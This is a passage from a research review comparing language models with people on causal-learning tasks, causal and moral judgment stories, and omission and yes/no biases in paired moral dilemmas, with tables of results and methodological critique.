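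A simple prompt can also improve the search. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) told models to take one property of their previous test and try its opposite. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's success rate on the blicket task rose from 57% to 86%, and it ran more tests that contradicted its current guess. With reasoning off, the success rate fell from 64% to 56%. These figures are generous, because a game counted as solved if any of up to 45 guesses was right. They also cover a third type of rule in addition to the usual two.

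The standard task may now be too easy for strong models. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) describes most text versions of children's reasoning tasks as trivial for frontier models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every standard conjunctive and disjunctive game right. However, the prompt named both rules, so the model never had to come up with the conjunctive rule itself. Researchers measuring the bias should leave the rules out of the instructions.

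Alderete and colleagues made the game harder by changing the rule without warning after the machine had lit a set number of times. In the hardest version, the new rule required three of the five objects together. The model solved 22 of the 30 games in which it saw at least one result after the change, and in all eight failures it named every object as a blicket. With an explicit plan to test single objects, then combinations, then review the evidence and verify the answer, it solved 31 of 33 such games. The plan did not help when the right objects worked only 70% of the time. The researchers work at a company, Amigo AI, and tested their own design on a single family of models.

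Alderete and colleagues also found a scoring problem that could affect any experiment with a hidden change. Some games ended immediately after the rule changed, before the model had seen any sign of it, so the model was bound to get these wrong. They excluded such games when measuring reasoning, but only after noticing the problem in their early results.

### Learning from what other people do

In Samiei and colleagues' study, 102 of the adults watched another participant's tests, so each observer had the same evidence as the person they watched. Under the conjunctive rule, 45% of the observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who chose the tests. For the rule, 69% of the observers were right, compared with 82% of those who chose. With 51 people in each group, the gap for objects is about 2.5 standard errors. The gap for the rule is about 1.5, which is weak evidence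 that choosing the tests helps people find the rule.

The remaining 102 people proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12% of them identified the right objects under the conjunctive rule, fewer than the 17% expected from picking two of the four at random. Samiei and colleagues take this to show that people learn best when they see the results of the tests they choose. A simpler explanation is that some participants mistook the results for those of their own tests and were misled by them.

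People watching someone else run tests might use social reasoning to work out what that person was trying to find out. The study did not measure whether observers did this, and the models took part only as active testers.

Gopnik and colleagues ran a version in which all the evidence is about how people act. Two dolls either play or refuse to play on two toys that look risky, and the participant explains why. If both dolls play on one toy and avoid the other, the toy is the better explanation. If one doll plays on both toys and the other on neither, the explanation is probably a difference between the dolls. The researchers scored explanations from 0 to 2 by how often they appealed to the situation. The average was 1.02 when the evidence favoured the situation, 0.20 when it favoured the dolls' characters, and 0.49 when it favoured neither.

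The ages at which people were most open to the less expected explanation also differed between machines and people. Twelve- to fourteen-year-olds had been as reluctant as adults to accept a conjunctive machine, but when the evidence supported situational explanations of behaviour, they gave more of them than either adults or six-year-olds. A bias about machines therefore doesn't predict a bias about people, even in humans. To find out whether a language model too readily attributes behaviour to character, a researcher would have to test it on stories like the one about the dolls, varying who plays on which toy.

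## Which details of a story change judgments of cause and blame

Stories about cause and blame, like the one about Grace and the powder, have no established correct answers, unlike blicket detector experiments, where the experimenter knows which objects activate the detector. The important questions are which details change people's answers and whether the same details change a model's.

### What changes people's answers

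Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Only administrative assistants may take them, and she has sent repeated reminders. One morning, Professor Smith and an administrative assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message, and no pens are left. Both people did the same thing, but participants agreed much more that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

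The professor broke a prescriptive norm, a rule about what people should do. People also tend to name an event as the cause when it is merely unusual, which is called breaking a statistical norm. They also blame a machine more readily when it malfunctions.

Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgments can affect causal ones. *Two types of typicality* argues instead that when people say an agent "caused" something, they usually mean something closer to "was responsible for it". A language model that names both pen-takers as causes may therefore have processed the rule correctly but used "cause" in its descriptive sense.

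Moral judgments also depend on how the question is worded. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act is wrong or permissible mainly by what the agent believed and intended, but when they assign blame or punishment, they also consider whether the agent caused the harm. A result about permissibility therefore can't be treated as a result about blame.

Most of the moral stories are based on the trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 65% of participants judged the sacrifice appropriate in the switch version and 27% in the footbridge version.

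These two stories differ in at least two details. The man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would survive even if that track were empty. Pushing the man also takes personal force, meaning that the agent's own body delivers the harm. An experimenter could separate the two details by adding a version in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the man, so that he is still a means but nobody touches him. Both details seem to matter. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication across 45 countries by Bago and colleagues (2022). People in every part of the world disapproved of personal force, though to varying degrees, and did so most reliably when the person harmed was also a means.

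People judge a killing more leniently if the victim would have died anyway. In one story, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else in the building, and the only way to save the others is to kill him first.

### The MoCa stories

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects stories like these from 24 papers published between 1976 and 2021. It includes 144 causal stories from 20 of the papers and 62 moral stories from the other four. For each story, 25 people in the United States and Britain answered a yes-or-no question such as "Did Billy cause the horse to break?", for a total of 5,150 answers.

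Nie and colleagues labeled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They labeled each model's probability of "yes" the same way and scored the model by how often its label matched the people's. The chat models didn't provide probabilities, so they answered each story once, and "not sure" counted as 50%.

GPT-4 scored highest on both sets, with 43.1% on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older model, scored 34.0% and 26.6%. Bigger models generally agreed more with people, but post-training had mixed effects. Text-davinci-003 came close to GPT-4 on the causal stories, with 41.3%, but scored only 20.2% on the moral ones.

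All of these scores are less impressive than they look. People were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a rule that called every moral story ambiguous would have scored 46.8%, higher than GPT-4. On the causal stories, answering "no" every time would have scored 34.7%. The scoring also put chat models at a disadvantage, because one that never said "not sure" could not have scored above 53% on the moral stories. Each story's label also came from only 25 answers. If the population is evenly split on a story, a sample of that size will still produce a "yes" or "no" label about 23% of the time.

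The uncertainty in GPT-4's results is probably larger than the paper's margins of 5.9 and 8.9 points, because the usual formula gives margins of about 8 points for 144 independent stories and 12 for 62.

GPT-4's results look better when the stories that divided people are excluded. Given one moral story to which most people answered "yes" and one to which most answered "no", it favored "yes" more strongly for the first story 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For causal stories, the figure was 61%.

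Nie and colleagues also tested two GPT-3.5 models with 25 personas, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist". Agreement with people ranged from 18.5% to 37.1% on the moral stories, depending on the persona, but only from about 37% to 43% on the causal stories. The most human-like persona on the moral stories was "Allen Lee is a really cool guy". This suggests that chance strongly affected the ranking, since with 25 personas and 62 stories, one was bound to do well.

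An automated search for better prompts found "James is a consequentialist", meaning that James judges acts by their outcomes. The prompt raised text-davinci-002's agreement with people on the moral stories from 32.3% to 40.4%. But on the stories where people clearly leaned one way, the model's ability to tell acts people accept ("yes") from acts they don't ("no") fell from 67% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

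### Measuring the effect of one detail

Overall agreement can't show which details a model responds to. To find out, Nie and colleagues borrowed a measure from conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles, such as those of political candidates, that vary in several attributes at once. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) credits a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues with establishing the method in political science. Two profiles differ in many ways, so comparing them as wholes would reveal little. Researchers instead estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute.

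*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes and all the others stay fixed, averaged over the combinations of those other attributes. For a story about an abnormal or a normal event, this becomes

AMCE = Σ over combinations c of [P(yes | abnormal, c) − P(yes | normal, c)] × P(c)

where c stands for everything else that varies, such as whether the agent acted or failed to act. Nie and colleagues estimated it with a simple difference in means:

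estimate = (average "yes" rate of stories with the feature) − (average "yes" rate of stories without it)

Suppose two stories about abnormal events have "yes" rates of 0.80 and 0.60, and two about normal events have rates of 0.50 and 0.40. The averages are 0.70 and 0.45, so an abnormal event is an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to count as the cause. Nie and colleagues found about the same difference for people.

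The table compares people with the models of 2023.

| Detail | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The event is abnormal | More likely to call it the cause | Text-davinci-003 had a stronger tendency than people, and the smallest models had none |
| The norm is a rule, not just what usually happens | More likely to call the event the cause | GPT-4, Claude v1 and text-davinci-002 agreed with people; text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned the other way |
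| The agent also saves himself or herself | More permissible | Claude v1 agreed with people; GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 leaned the other way |
| The harm is a means, not a side effect | Less permissible | No model had a clear tendency |
| The agent uses personal force | Less permissible | Only GPT-4 and ChatGPT agreed with people |
| The harm was inevitable | More permissible | GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude v1 had a much stronger tendency than the other models |

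These results show differences between models that don't appear in overall agreement scores. The two davinci models had similar overall agreement on causal stories (37.8% and 41.3%), but they responded in opposite ways to the type of norm. OpenAI had built text-davinci-003 by further training text-davinci-002 on human ratings, which may have caused the reversal.

A model's difference from people is not always a fault. Nie and colleagues suggest that people make exceptions for themselves but want others to be altruistic, so a model trained on people's ratings of its answers could end up less self-interested than the raters, which few users would object to.

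### Whether the models understood the stories

A model could also differ from people because it misread the story. To check, Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain answers that had differed from people's, using ten stories per model from each set. They then counted the explanations that got the facts of the story wrong.

| Model | Misread causal stories | Misread moral stories |
|---|---|---|
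| Text-curie-001 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude v1 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Misreading therefore explains most of the small model's disagreements about causes but probably few of GPT-4's. Finding no misreadings in only ten stories is still compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. A model can also state the facts correctly in its explanation without having used them to reach its answer. Nie and colleagues read the explanations and concluded that the larger models tended to apply the same principle whatever the circumstances, and often preferred not to act.

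A model can also get every fact in a story right but miss a distinction that affects people's judgments. Nie and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the relevant passage from each story, along with some examples, and asked which version of a detail it contained. The model was right 85.5% of the time for causal details and 70.9% for moral ones. When asked whether a harm was a means or a side effect, it was right only 57.9% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always giving the more common label. It may have failed to respond to this distinction simply because it couldn't identify it.

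### Is the difference in means an AMCE?

In a true conjoint experiment, a computer sets each attribute at random, so the other attributes balance out. Researchers wrote the MoCa stories for different papers, each with its own purpose. If stories about abnormal events also tend to differ in some other way, the difference in means combines both effects.

For example, suppose abnormality has no effect at all, and people say "yes" 80% of the time when the story asks about an action and 30% of the time when it asks about a failure to act. If eight out of ten abnormal-event stories are about actions, but only three out of ten normal-event stories are, then

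abnormal: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70

normal: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.45

The estimate is 0.25 again, although the true AMCE is zero.

Nie and colleagues argue that story details should vary almost randomly across papers that tested different theories, but they concede that their choice of stories may have biased the estimates. They favoured pairs of causal stories for which the original paper had found a significant change in people's judgments. This probably exaggerates the human effects, so a model with ordinary human sensitivity could look insensitive by comparison.

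People and models answered the same stories, so a gap between their answers still shows that they respond differently to something. But the analysis can't guarantee that they are responding differently to the detail named in the label.

The moral set is also too small for most of these comparisons. About 48 stories are labeled for whether they involve personal force. If a chat model says "yes" to half the stories with personal force and half of those without, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. GPT-4 seemed to prefer intervening on the thing causing the harm, such as a hijacked plane, over intervening on its potential victims, but the uncertainty interval included zero. Because the sample is so small, the lack of a clear preference about means and side effects is also weak evidence that the models were indifferent.

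### Changing one detail at a time

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) avoided the mixing problem by adapting the method behind BigToM to write every combination of details for each story. The harm could be a means or a side effect, avoidable or inevitable, and the result of acting or of failing to prevent something. This gave eight versions of each of 50 stories. They tested 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on ten of the stories.

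People found harm less permissible when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Avoidability had more than twice the effect. Both models' judgments showed the same two effects. GPT-4 therefore distinguished means from side effects here, although it had shown no clear tendency on the MoCa stories.

The two results may differ because of the design, but the stories also differ. The new stories involve mild harms and use the phrase "as a means to". In one, Noor renovates a park "as a means to improve some of the park's facilities", and residents temporarily lose the use of it. The phrase makes the renovation the means, while the residents' loss looks more like a side effect. If other stories have this flaw, the true effect of harming someone as a means could be larger than Fränken and colleagues measured.

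Yang and colleagues used a similar design to test models from 2024 and 2025. They independently varied personal force, whether the harm was a means to an end, and whether the decision-maker benefited. When the scenarios were presented as text, most models were less willing to act if the harm was a means. For Llama 3.2 90B, the effect was −0.42 in log-odds, enough to lower a 50% chance of acting to about 40%. GPT-4o mini showed no significant effect. Models were also generally less willing to act when the decision-maker would benefit, as GPT-4 had been in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more tolerant of self-interest than the others.

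These effects depended on the medium. When Yang and colleagues showed Llama the dilemma as a picture with the text embedded in it, its tendency to avoid using harm as a means disappeared (+0.06). They didn't collect human answers, so their results show what changes the models' answers but not how closely the models match people.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made small edits to 302 dilemmas in which the agent could break a moral rule. One edit spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and another replaced strangers with family or friends. Each edited story can be compared with its original, so the average difference is an average marginal component effect (AMCE).

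Across 22 models, the edits typically made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Models that firmly followed rules in the original stories shifted about as much as the rest. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on models but the smallest on the 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas, at 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for suffering and 12.2 for personal ties. All three edits supply a reason to break the rule, so a model that is swayed by any added reason would show all three effects. An irrelevant added sentence, like the one about the school of fish in the story about Mei's oyster, would be a useful control.

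Sauter and Schirmer also scored the original dilemmas with MoCa's three-way measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 50% of them, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small and much older model, agreed on 35%. But when the dilemmas were edited, OpenHermes's judgments shifted more like people's did. For the edit about suffering, its shifts correlated with people's at 0.61 across the stories, compared with 0.20 for Claude.

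This is the clearest evidence against using overall agreement to predict which details change a model's judgments, but the correlations are uncertain. If participants were split equally among the versions of a dilemma, about 33 people answered each one, and each shift in human judgments has a margin of error of 24 points. With 20 dilemmas, any correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

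### Causal judgments in newer models

Newer models still have trouble with stories like the one about the pens. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) used 187 stories about causes and intentions from an earlier benchmark, each with a yes or no question scored against the answer most people gave. GPT-4o matched the majority on 62.4% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 68.7% and DeepSeek-V3 on 69.2%. The average person scored 69.6%, because the majority's answer counts as correct even when people are closely divided.

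GPT-4o did much better on questions about intention (85.2%) than on questions about causes (54.9%). The average does not show this gap, much as MoCa's overall scores did not show the reversal between the two davinci models.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the causal stories to make a larger set of 1,093. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.1% on this set, barely above the 53.8% it would have got by always answering "yes". Writing out its reasoning evidently didn't lead it to people's answers. R1's score rose to 69.7% when it instead filled in a list of details about each story, such as whether an event broke a norm, and a fixed rule combined them into an answer.

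The gain suggests that R1 could identify many of the relevant details but didn't combine them as people do. However, Zhang and colleagues had checked that their rule gave the expected answer to every rewritten story when given the correct details, so the rule had a built-in advantage. The rewritten stories also kept the originals' answers, and four people who tried 100 of them averaged only 66%.

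*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports a failure that resembles the original pen problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 45% of the causal questions correctly. When one person's contribution is normal and another's is unusual or against the rules, people tend to name only the second person as the cause, but Gemini's answers included the first as well. The task was to give the answer that most people would give, so these errors are harder to defend as a purely descriptive use of "cause".

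Fine-tuning can also introduce human-like patterns of judgment. In a 2003 story by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable plan, knowing that it will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little of this asymmetry in pretrained models and significantly more in the fine-tuned version of every model tested.

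### Responsibility and blame in 2026

Some newer models closely match people's average ratings of responsibility. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) used a healthcare story with three questions, each on a five-point scale. On responsibility for the behaviour, models and people gave almost the same average. On responsibility for the disease, people averaged 3.94, reasoning models 3.91 and other models 3.66. On responsibility for being deprived of something, the averages were 3.56, 3.55 and 3.23 respectively. Reasoning models are therefore not always further from people than other models are, although R1's result might suggest otherwise. Similar averages on one story don't show that the same details affect the judgments of models and people.

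*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 32 models and 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of them and orders a strike on it anyway. The last person in the chain of command is a soldier who also knows about the workers. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

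The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the expected level 58% of the time, and its ranking of the characters within a story had a correlation of 0.63 with the expected ranking. Most models matched the expected level more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked the characters more accurately by blame.

The "human" answers came from two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both agreed. This makes the answer key less ambiguous than MoCa's, but it leaves out the disagreement that MoCa was designed to represent. The controlled stories also come from only 11 templates, so the thousands of questions amount to far fewer independent tests.

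Yu and colleagues also looked for these details in the internal activity of five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to read from this activity whether, for example, a character had acted intentionally. Then they shifted the activity in the direction the classifier associated with intention and checked whether the model assigned more responsibility or blame. They compared the results with those of shifts in random directions. Intention and obligation, meaning a duty to prevent the harm, had the most consistent effects. At some depths, they had the expected effect on both judgments in all five models. Whether the character could have prevented the harm had the least consistent effect.

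This method avoids some of the problems of comparing stories, because the text stays the same while the internal signal changes. But it tests only whether the judgment moves in the direction that psychological theory predicts, not whether it moves as far as people's judgments do. The result for these small models may also not hold for much stronger ones such as Grok-4.3.

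## Moral dilemmas asked in opposite framings

Nie and colleagues read models' explanations of their moral judgments and noticed a frequent preference for not acting. One question per story can't confirm this preference. When a model answers "no" to whether someone should intervene, the answer may reflect a judgment that intervening leads to a worse outcome, a preference for not acting whatever the outcome, or a tendency to say "no" more often than "yes". Researchers can start to separate these explanations with paired framing, which means asking about the same dilemma twice and swapping which outcome follows from acting and which from not acting.

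### The injured deer

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer is lying on the road, badly hurt, and a friend in the car knows how to euthanise it. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's decision, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. If the driver does nothing, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

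| "Will you have your friend euthanise the deer?" | "Will you stop your friend?" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently favours euthanasia |
| No | Yes | Consistently opposes euthanasia |
| No | No | Omission bias: never acts, though the outcomes are opposite |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias: always acts, though the outcomes are opposite |

Omission bias is a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. It differs from status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. *CogBias* (2026) credits Ritov and Baron's 1992 experiments with separating the two. The deer pair also separates them, because in the second version doing nothing leads to a large change in the deer's condition.

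"Bias" is a slightly loaded word, because two "no" answers contradict each other only if the outcome is all that matters. A driver who thinks the decision belongs to the friend could reasonably refuse both to give the order and to stop it, and some moral theories treat causing a harm as worse than allowing it. Lee and colleagues' measure shows only that the respondent's choice doesn't follow the outcome. They accept that it doesn't show whether acting or not acting is morally better.

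### People and models on the same dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) make the main comparison with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, which are all old models now. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes four studies. In the first, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. They also answered nine collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether a household saves water in a drought.

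In the moral dilemmas, models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The models' preference for inaction also appeared in a second study, which reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and had 474 new participants, and in a third, which used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

The size of the effect is clearest in the collective action problems. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it required acting, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. So

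average altruism = (50 + 99) / 2 ≈ 75%

effect of not having to act = 99 − 50 ≈ 49 percentage points

The same two calculations for people give 50% and roughly zero. A researcher who had asked only about problems where doing nothing was the altruistic option would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly unselfish. These figures don't measure the size of the omission bias in the moral dilemmas, where people also tended to prefer inaction.

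Cheung and colleagues found a separate yes-or-no bias, a tendency to favor one of those words regardless of what it means in context. Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. Respondents could be asked whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, and omission bias can't explain it. 404 Media reports that switching the question this way in the Reddit-style problems made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

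The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases come from. The version trained as a chat assistant showed both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. Further training alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the biases, and the cause is probably what developers reward in an assistant. The evidence covers only one family of models, though. The pretrained version may also have shown no average preference for "no" or for inaction because it answered almost at random. To check this, the researcher needs to know how often its two answers to a dilemma agreed.

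### The OMIT scenarios

To test more dilemmas than Cheung and colleagues had, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite each of 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, an earlier collection, as a pair with opposite framings. Fränken and colleagues had also used a language model to write moral dilemmas, but they asked people and models to judge a harm rather than make the same choice with the default reversed.

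The instructions to GPT-5 usefully specified that when another person was about to carry out the action, that person could not be the agent's boss, commander or other superior, because a model might then decline to interfere out of deference. But some of the rewritten pairs differ in more than the default. In one, a person short of money owes an old debt to a relative who has become rich, and has either not started to repay it or has already scheduled a bank transfer. Someone who has scheduled a payment has presumably decided to make it, and that is a reason not to cancel it, separate from any preference for inaction.

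After this step, 657 usable pairs remained. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair five times, playing a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one of these characters consistently favoured the action and at least one consistently opposed it.

The choice of scenarios strongly affects the results. Across the eight models in the main test, the average omission-bias rate was 30% on the selected scenarios, 17% on a random sample of all 657, and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. The 30% comes from a set built to bring out the bias, so it isn't a good estimate of the rate for moral questions in general. Lee and colleagues argue that the scenarios on which moral theories disagree are the hard ones, where a model is more likely to default to doing nothing.

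The table gives the results for the eight models and for five more that Lee and colleagues tested as a supplement. The last column is the omission-bias rate minus the action-bias rate.

| Model | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Consistent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | +54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | +44.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | +42.7 |
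| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | +25.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | +22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | +20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | +19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | +17.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | +15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | −2.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | −2.8 |
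| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | −16.4 |
| *Tossing a coin* | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

The coin matters for reading the other rows. A respondent that picked every answer at random would say "no" to both questions a quarter of the time, and by Lee and colleagues' definition each of those pairs counts as omission bias. It would also say "yes" to both a quarter of the time. An omission-bias rate of 25% could thus come from a strong preference for inaction or from no preference about anything. The difference between the two rates tells these apart. Each consistent pair contains one "yes" and one "no", so those pairs cancel out, and

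omission-bias rate − action-bias rate = 2 × (share of all answers that are "no") − 1

For Gemma-3-12B, the difference of 54 points means that 77% of its answers were "no". A respondent that ignored the stories and said "no" at random at that rate would say "no" to both questions in 59% of pairs and be consistent in 35%. Gemma was consistent in 44%, so the content of the dilemmas had only a modest influence on its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash has nearly the lowest omission-bias rate in the table, but it was inconsistent in 29% of pairs, mostly because it said "yes" to both questions, which it did in 23% of pairs. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the 13 models and favored neither "yes" nor "no", although an earlier test found that it strongly preferred inaction. The two studies used different dilemmas and wording, and possibly different versions of the model.

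In all three model families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias and was more consistent. They don't claim that this holds in general, because models of different sizes can also differ in how their developers trained them.

No people answered the OMIT scenarios, so the study can't show whether any of these rates is higher or lower than a person's. Cheung and colleagues found that models exceed people, but they used other dilemmas, so their finding doesn't provide this comparison. For a human baseline, each participant would need to answer both versions of a dilemma, preferably some time apart, because people who see them together may notice the reversal and match their second answer to the first.

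### When "no" always means doing nothing

In both versions of the deer story, as in every OMIT pair, "no" is the answer that favors inaction. A model that prefers inaction would therefore give the same answers as a model that habitually says "no", so the table above can't be used to distinguish the two.

Two more questions would. The researcher keeps the two situations and adds a wording of each in which "yes" means not acting:

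| Situation | Question | Favours euthanasia | Prefers not to act | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waits | Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | Yes | No | No |
| Friend waits | Will you leave the deer as it is? | No | Yes | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

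Suppose a model says "yes" to these questions 30%, 50%, 20% and 60% of the time, in that order. Across all four, it answers "no" 60% of the time, 10 points above an even split. It chooses not to act 65% of the time, 15 points above an even split, and it chooses euthanasia 55% of the time. A researcher using only the two OMIT questions would find that 75% of its answers were "no" and attribute all 25 points above an even split to omission bias. Those 25 points are the sum of the 10-point tendency to say "no" and the 15-point tendency not to act, and the same relation holds whatever the four percentages are.

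It is unknown how much each tendency contributes to OMIT's result, but there is good evidence that a bias towards saying "no" can be large. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. It found instead that models leaned towards "no" whether that word signalled agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models tested were already a generation old in 2025.

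*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models in 23 settings on 20 established dilemmas. The models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna but none of the strongest from December 2026. Each question asked either whether the model approved of an action or whether it opposed it. Huang compared how often a model endorsed the action when "yes" meant endorsing it with how often it did so when "no" meant endorsing it. The difference runs from −1, for a model that always says "no", to +1, for one that always says "yes".

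Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed before "no". Averaging over both printed orders, as with lettered options, removes the effect of position and leaves the effect of the word itself, which was −0.70. The other −0.21 came from position. So this model had a very strong pull towards the word "no" on Huang's dilemmas. That pull alone could explain its excess of "no" answers on OMIT, without any preference for inaction. With reasoning on, the −0.91 score moved 0.70 closer to zero.

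The newest models in the study behave differently. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off scored −0.08, close to zero bias. When Huang labelled the answers A and B and balanced their order, it scored +0.42, meaning that it favoured whichever answer affirmed the question. Presumably a bias towards the word "no" had cancelled out this preference in the first score. The four questions about the deer would not reveal the preference either, unless the researcher also asked them with neutral labels.

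Huang also found that the word and its position had little influence when a model strongly favored one answer to a dilemma, and the most influence when it barely favored either. This may be another reason OMIT's selected scenarios gave such high rates. Models are likely to have only weak preferences in dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and a tendency to say "no" can affect the answer most in those cases.

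Models still show some resistance to change when "yes" is the conservative answer. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on questions that included policy decisions. Asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said "yes" 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new. A habit of saying "no" would lower both figures, so it can't explain the gap. The gap is evidence of status quo bias rather than a preference for inaction, since continuing a policy also takes action. Some of this bias may be sensible, because a plan already in operation is known to be workable and abandoning it may be costly.

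Researchers can also avoid "yes" and "no" answers. Huang gave models the two courses of action and let them state a decision in their own words, which a second model then classified. Classifiers from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and in those replies they always agreed on which course the model had chosen. The results also agreed well with numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (a median correlation of 0.87). This method would remove the confound from OMIT with little extra work. Measuring omission bias would still require both versions of each story, because a freely worded "I would leave it to my friend" could express a view about the deer or a preference for staying out of it.

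### What prompting changed

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts to see whether they could reduce omission bias in their eight main models. The averages were:

| Prompt | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
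| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step halved the omission-bias rate, but half of that drop came from pairs that moved to "yes" twice, so consistency rose by only 8 points. On average, the prompt completely removed the lean towards "no", since the two kinds of inconsistent pair became equally common. We would expect this if reasoning mainly weakened a habit of saying "no", as it did for Sonnet 4.5 in Huang's study.

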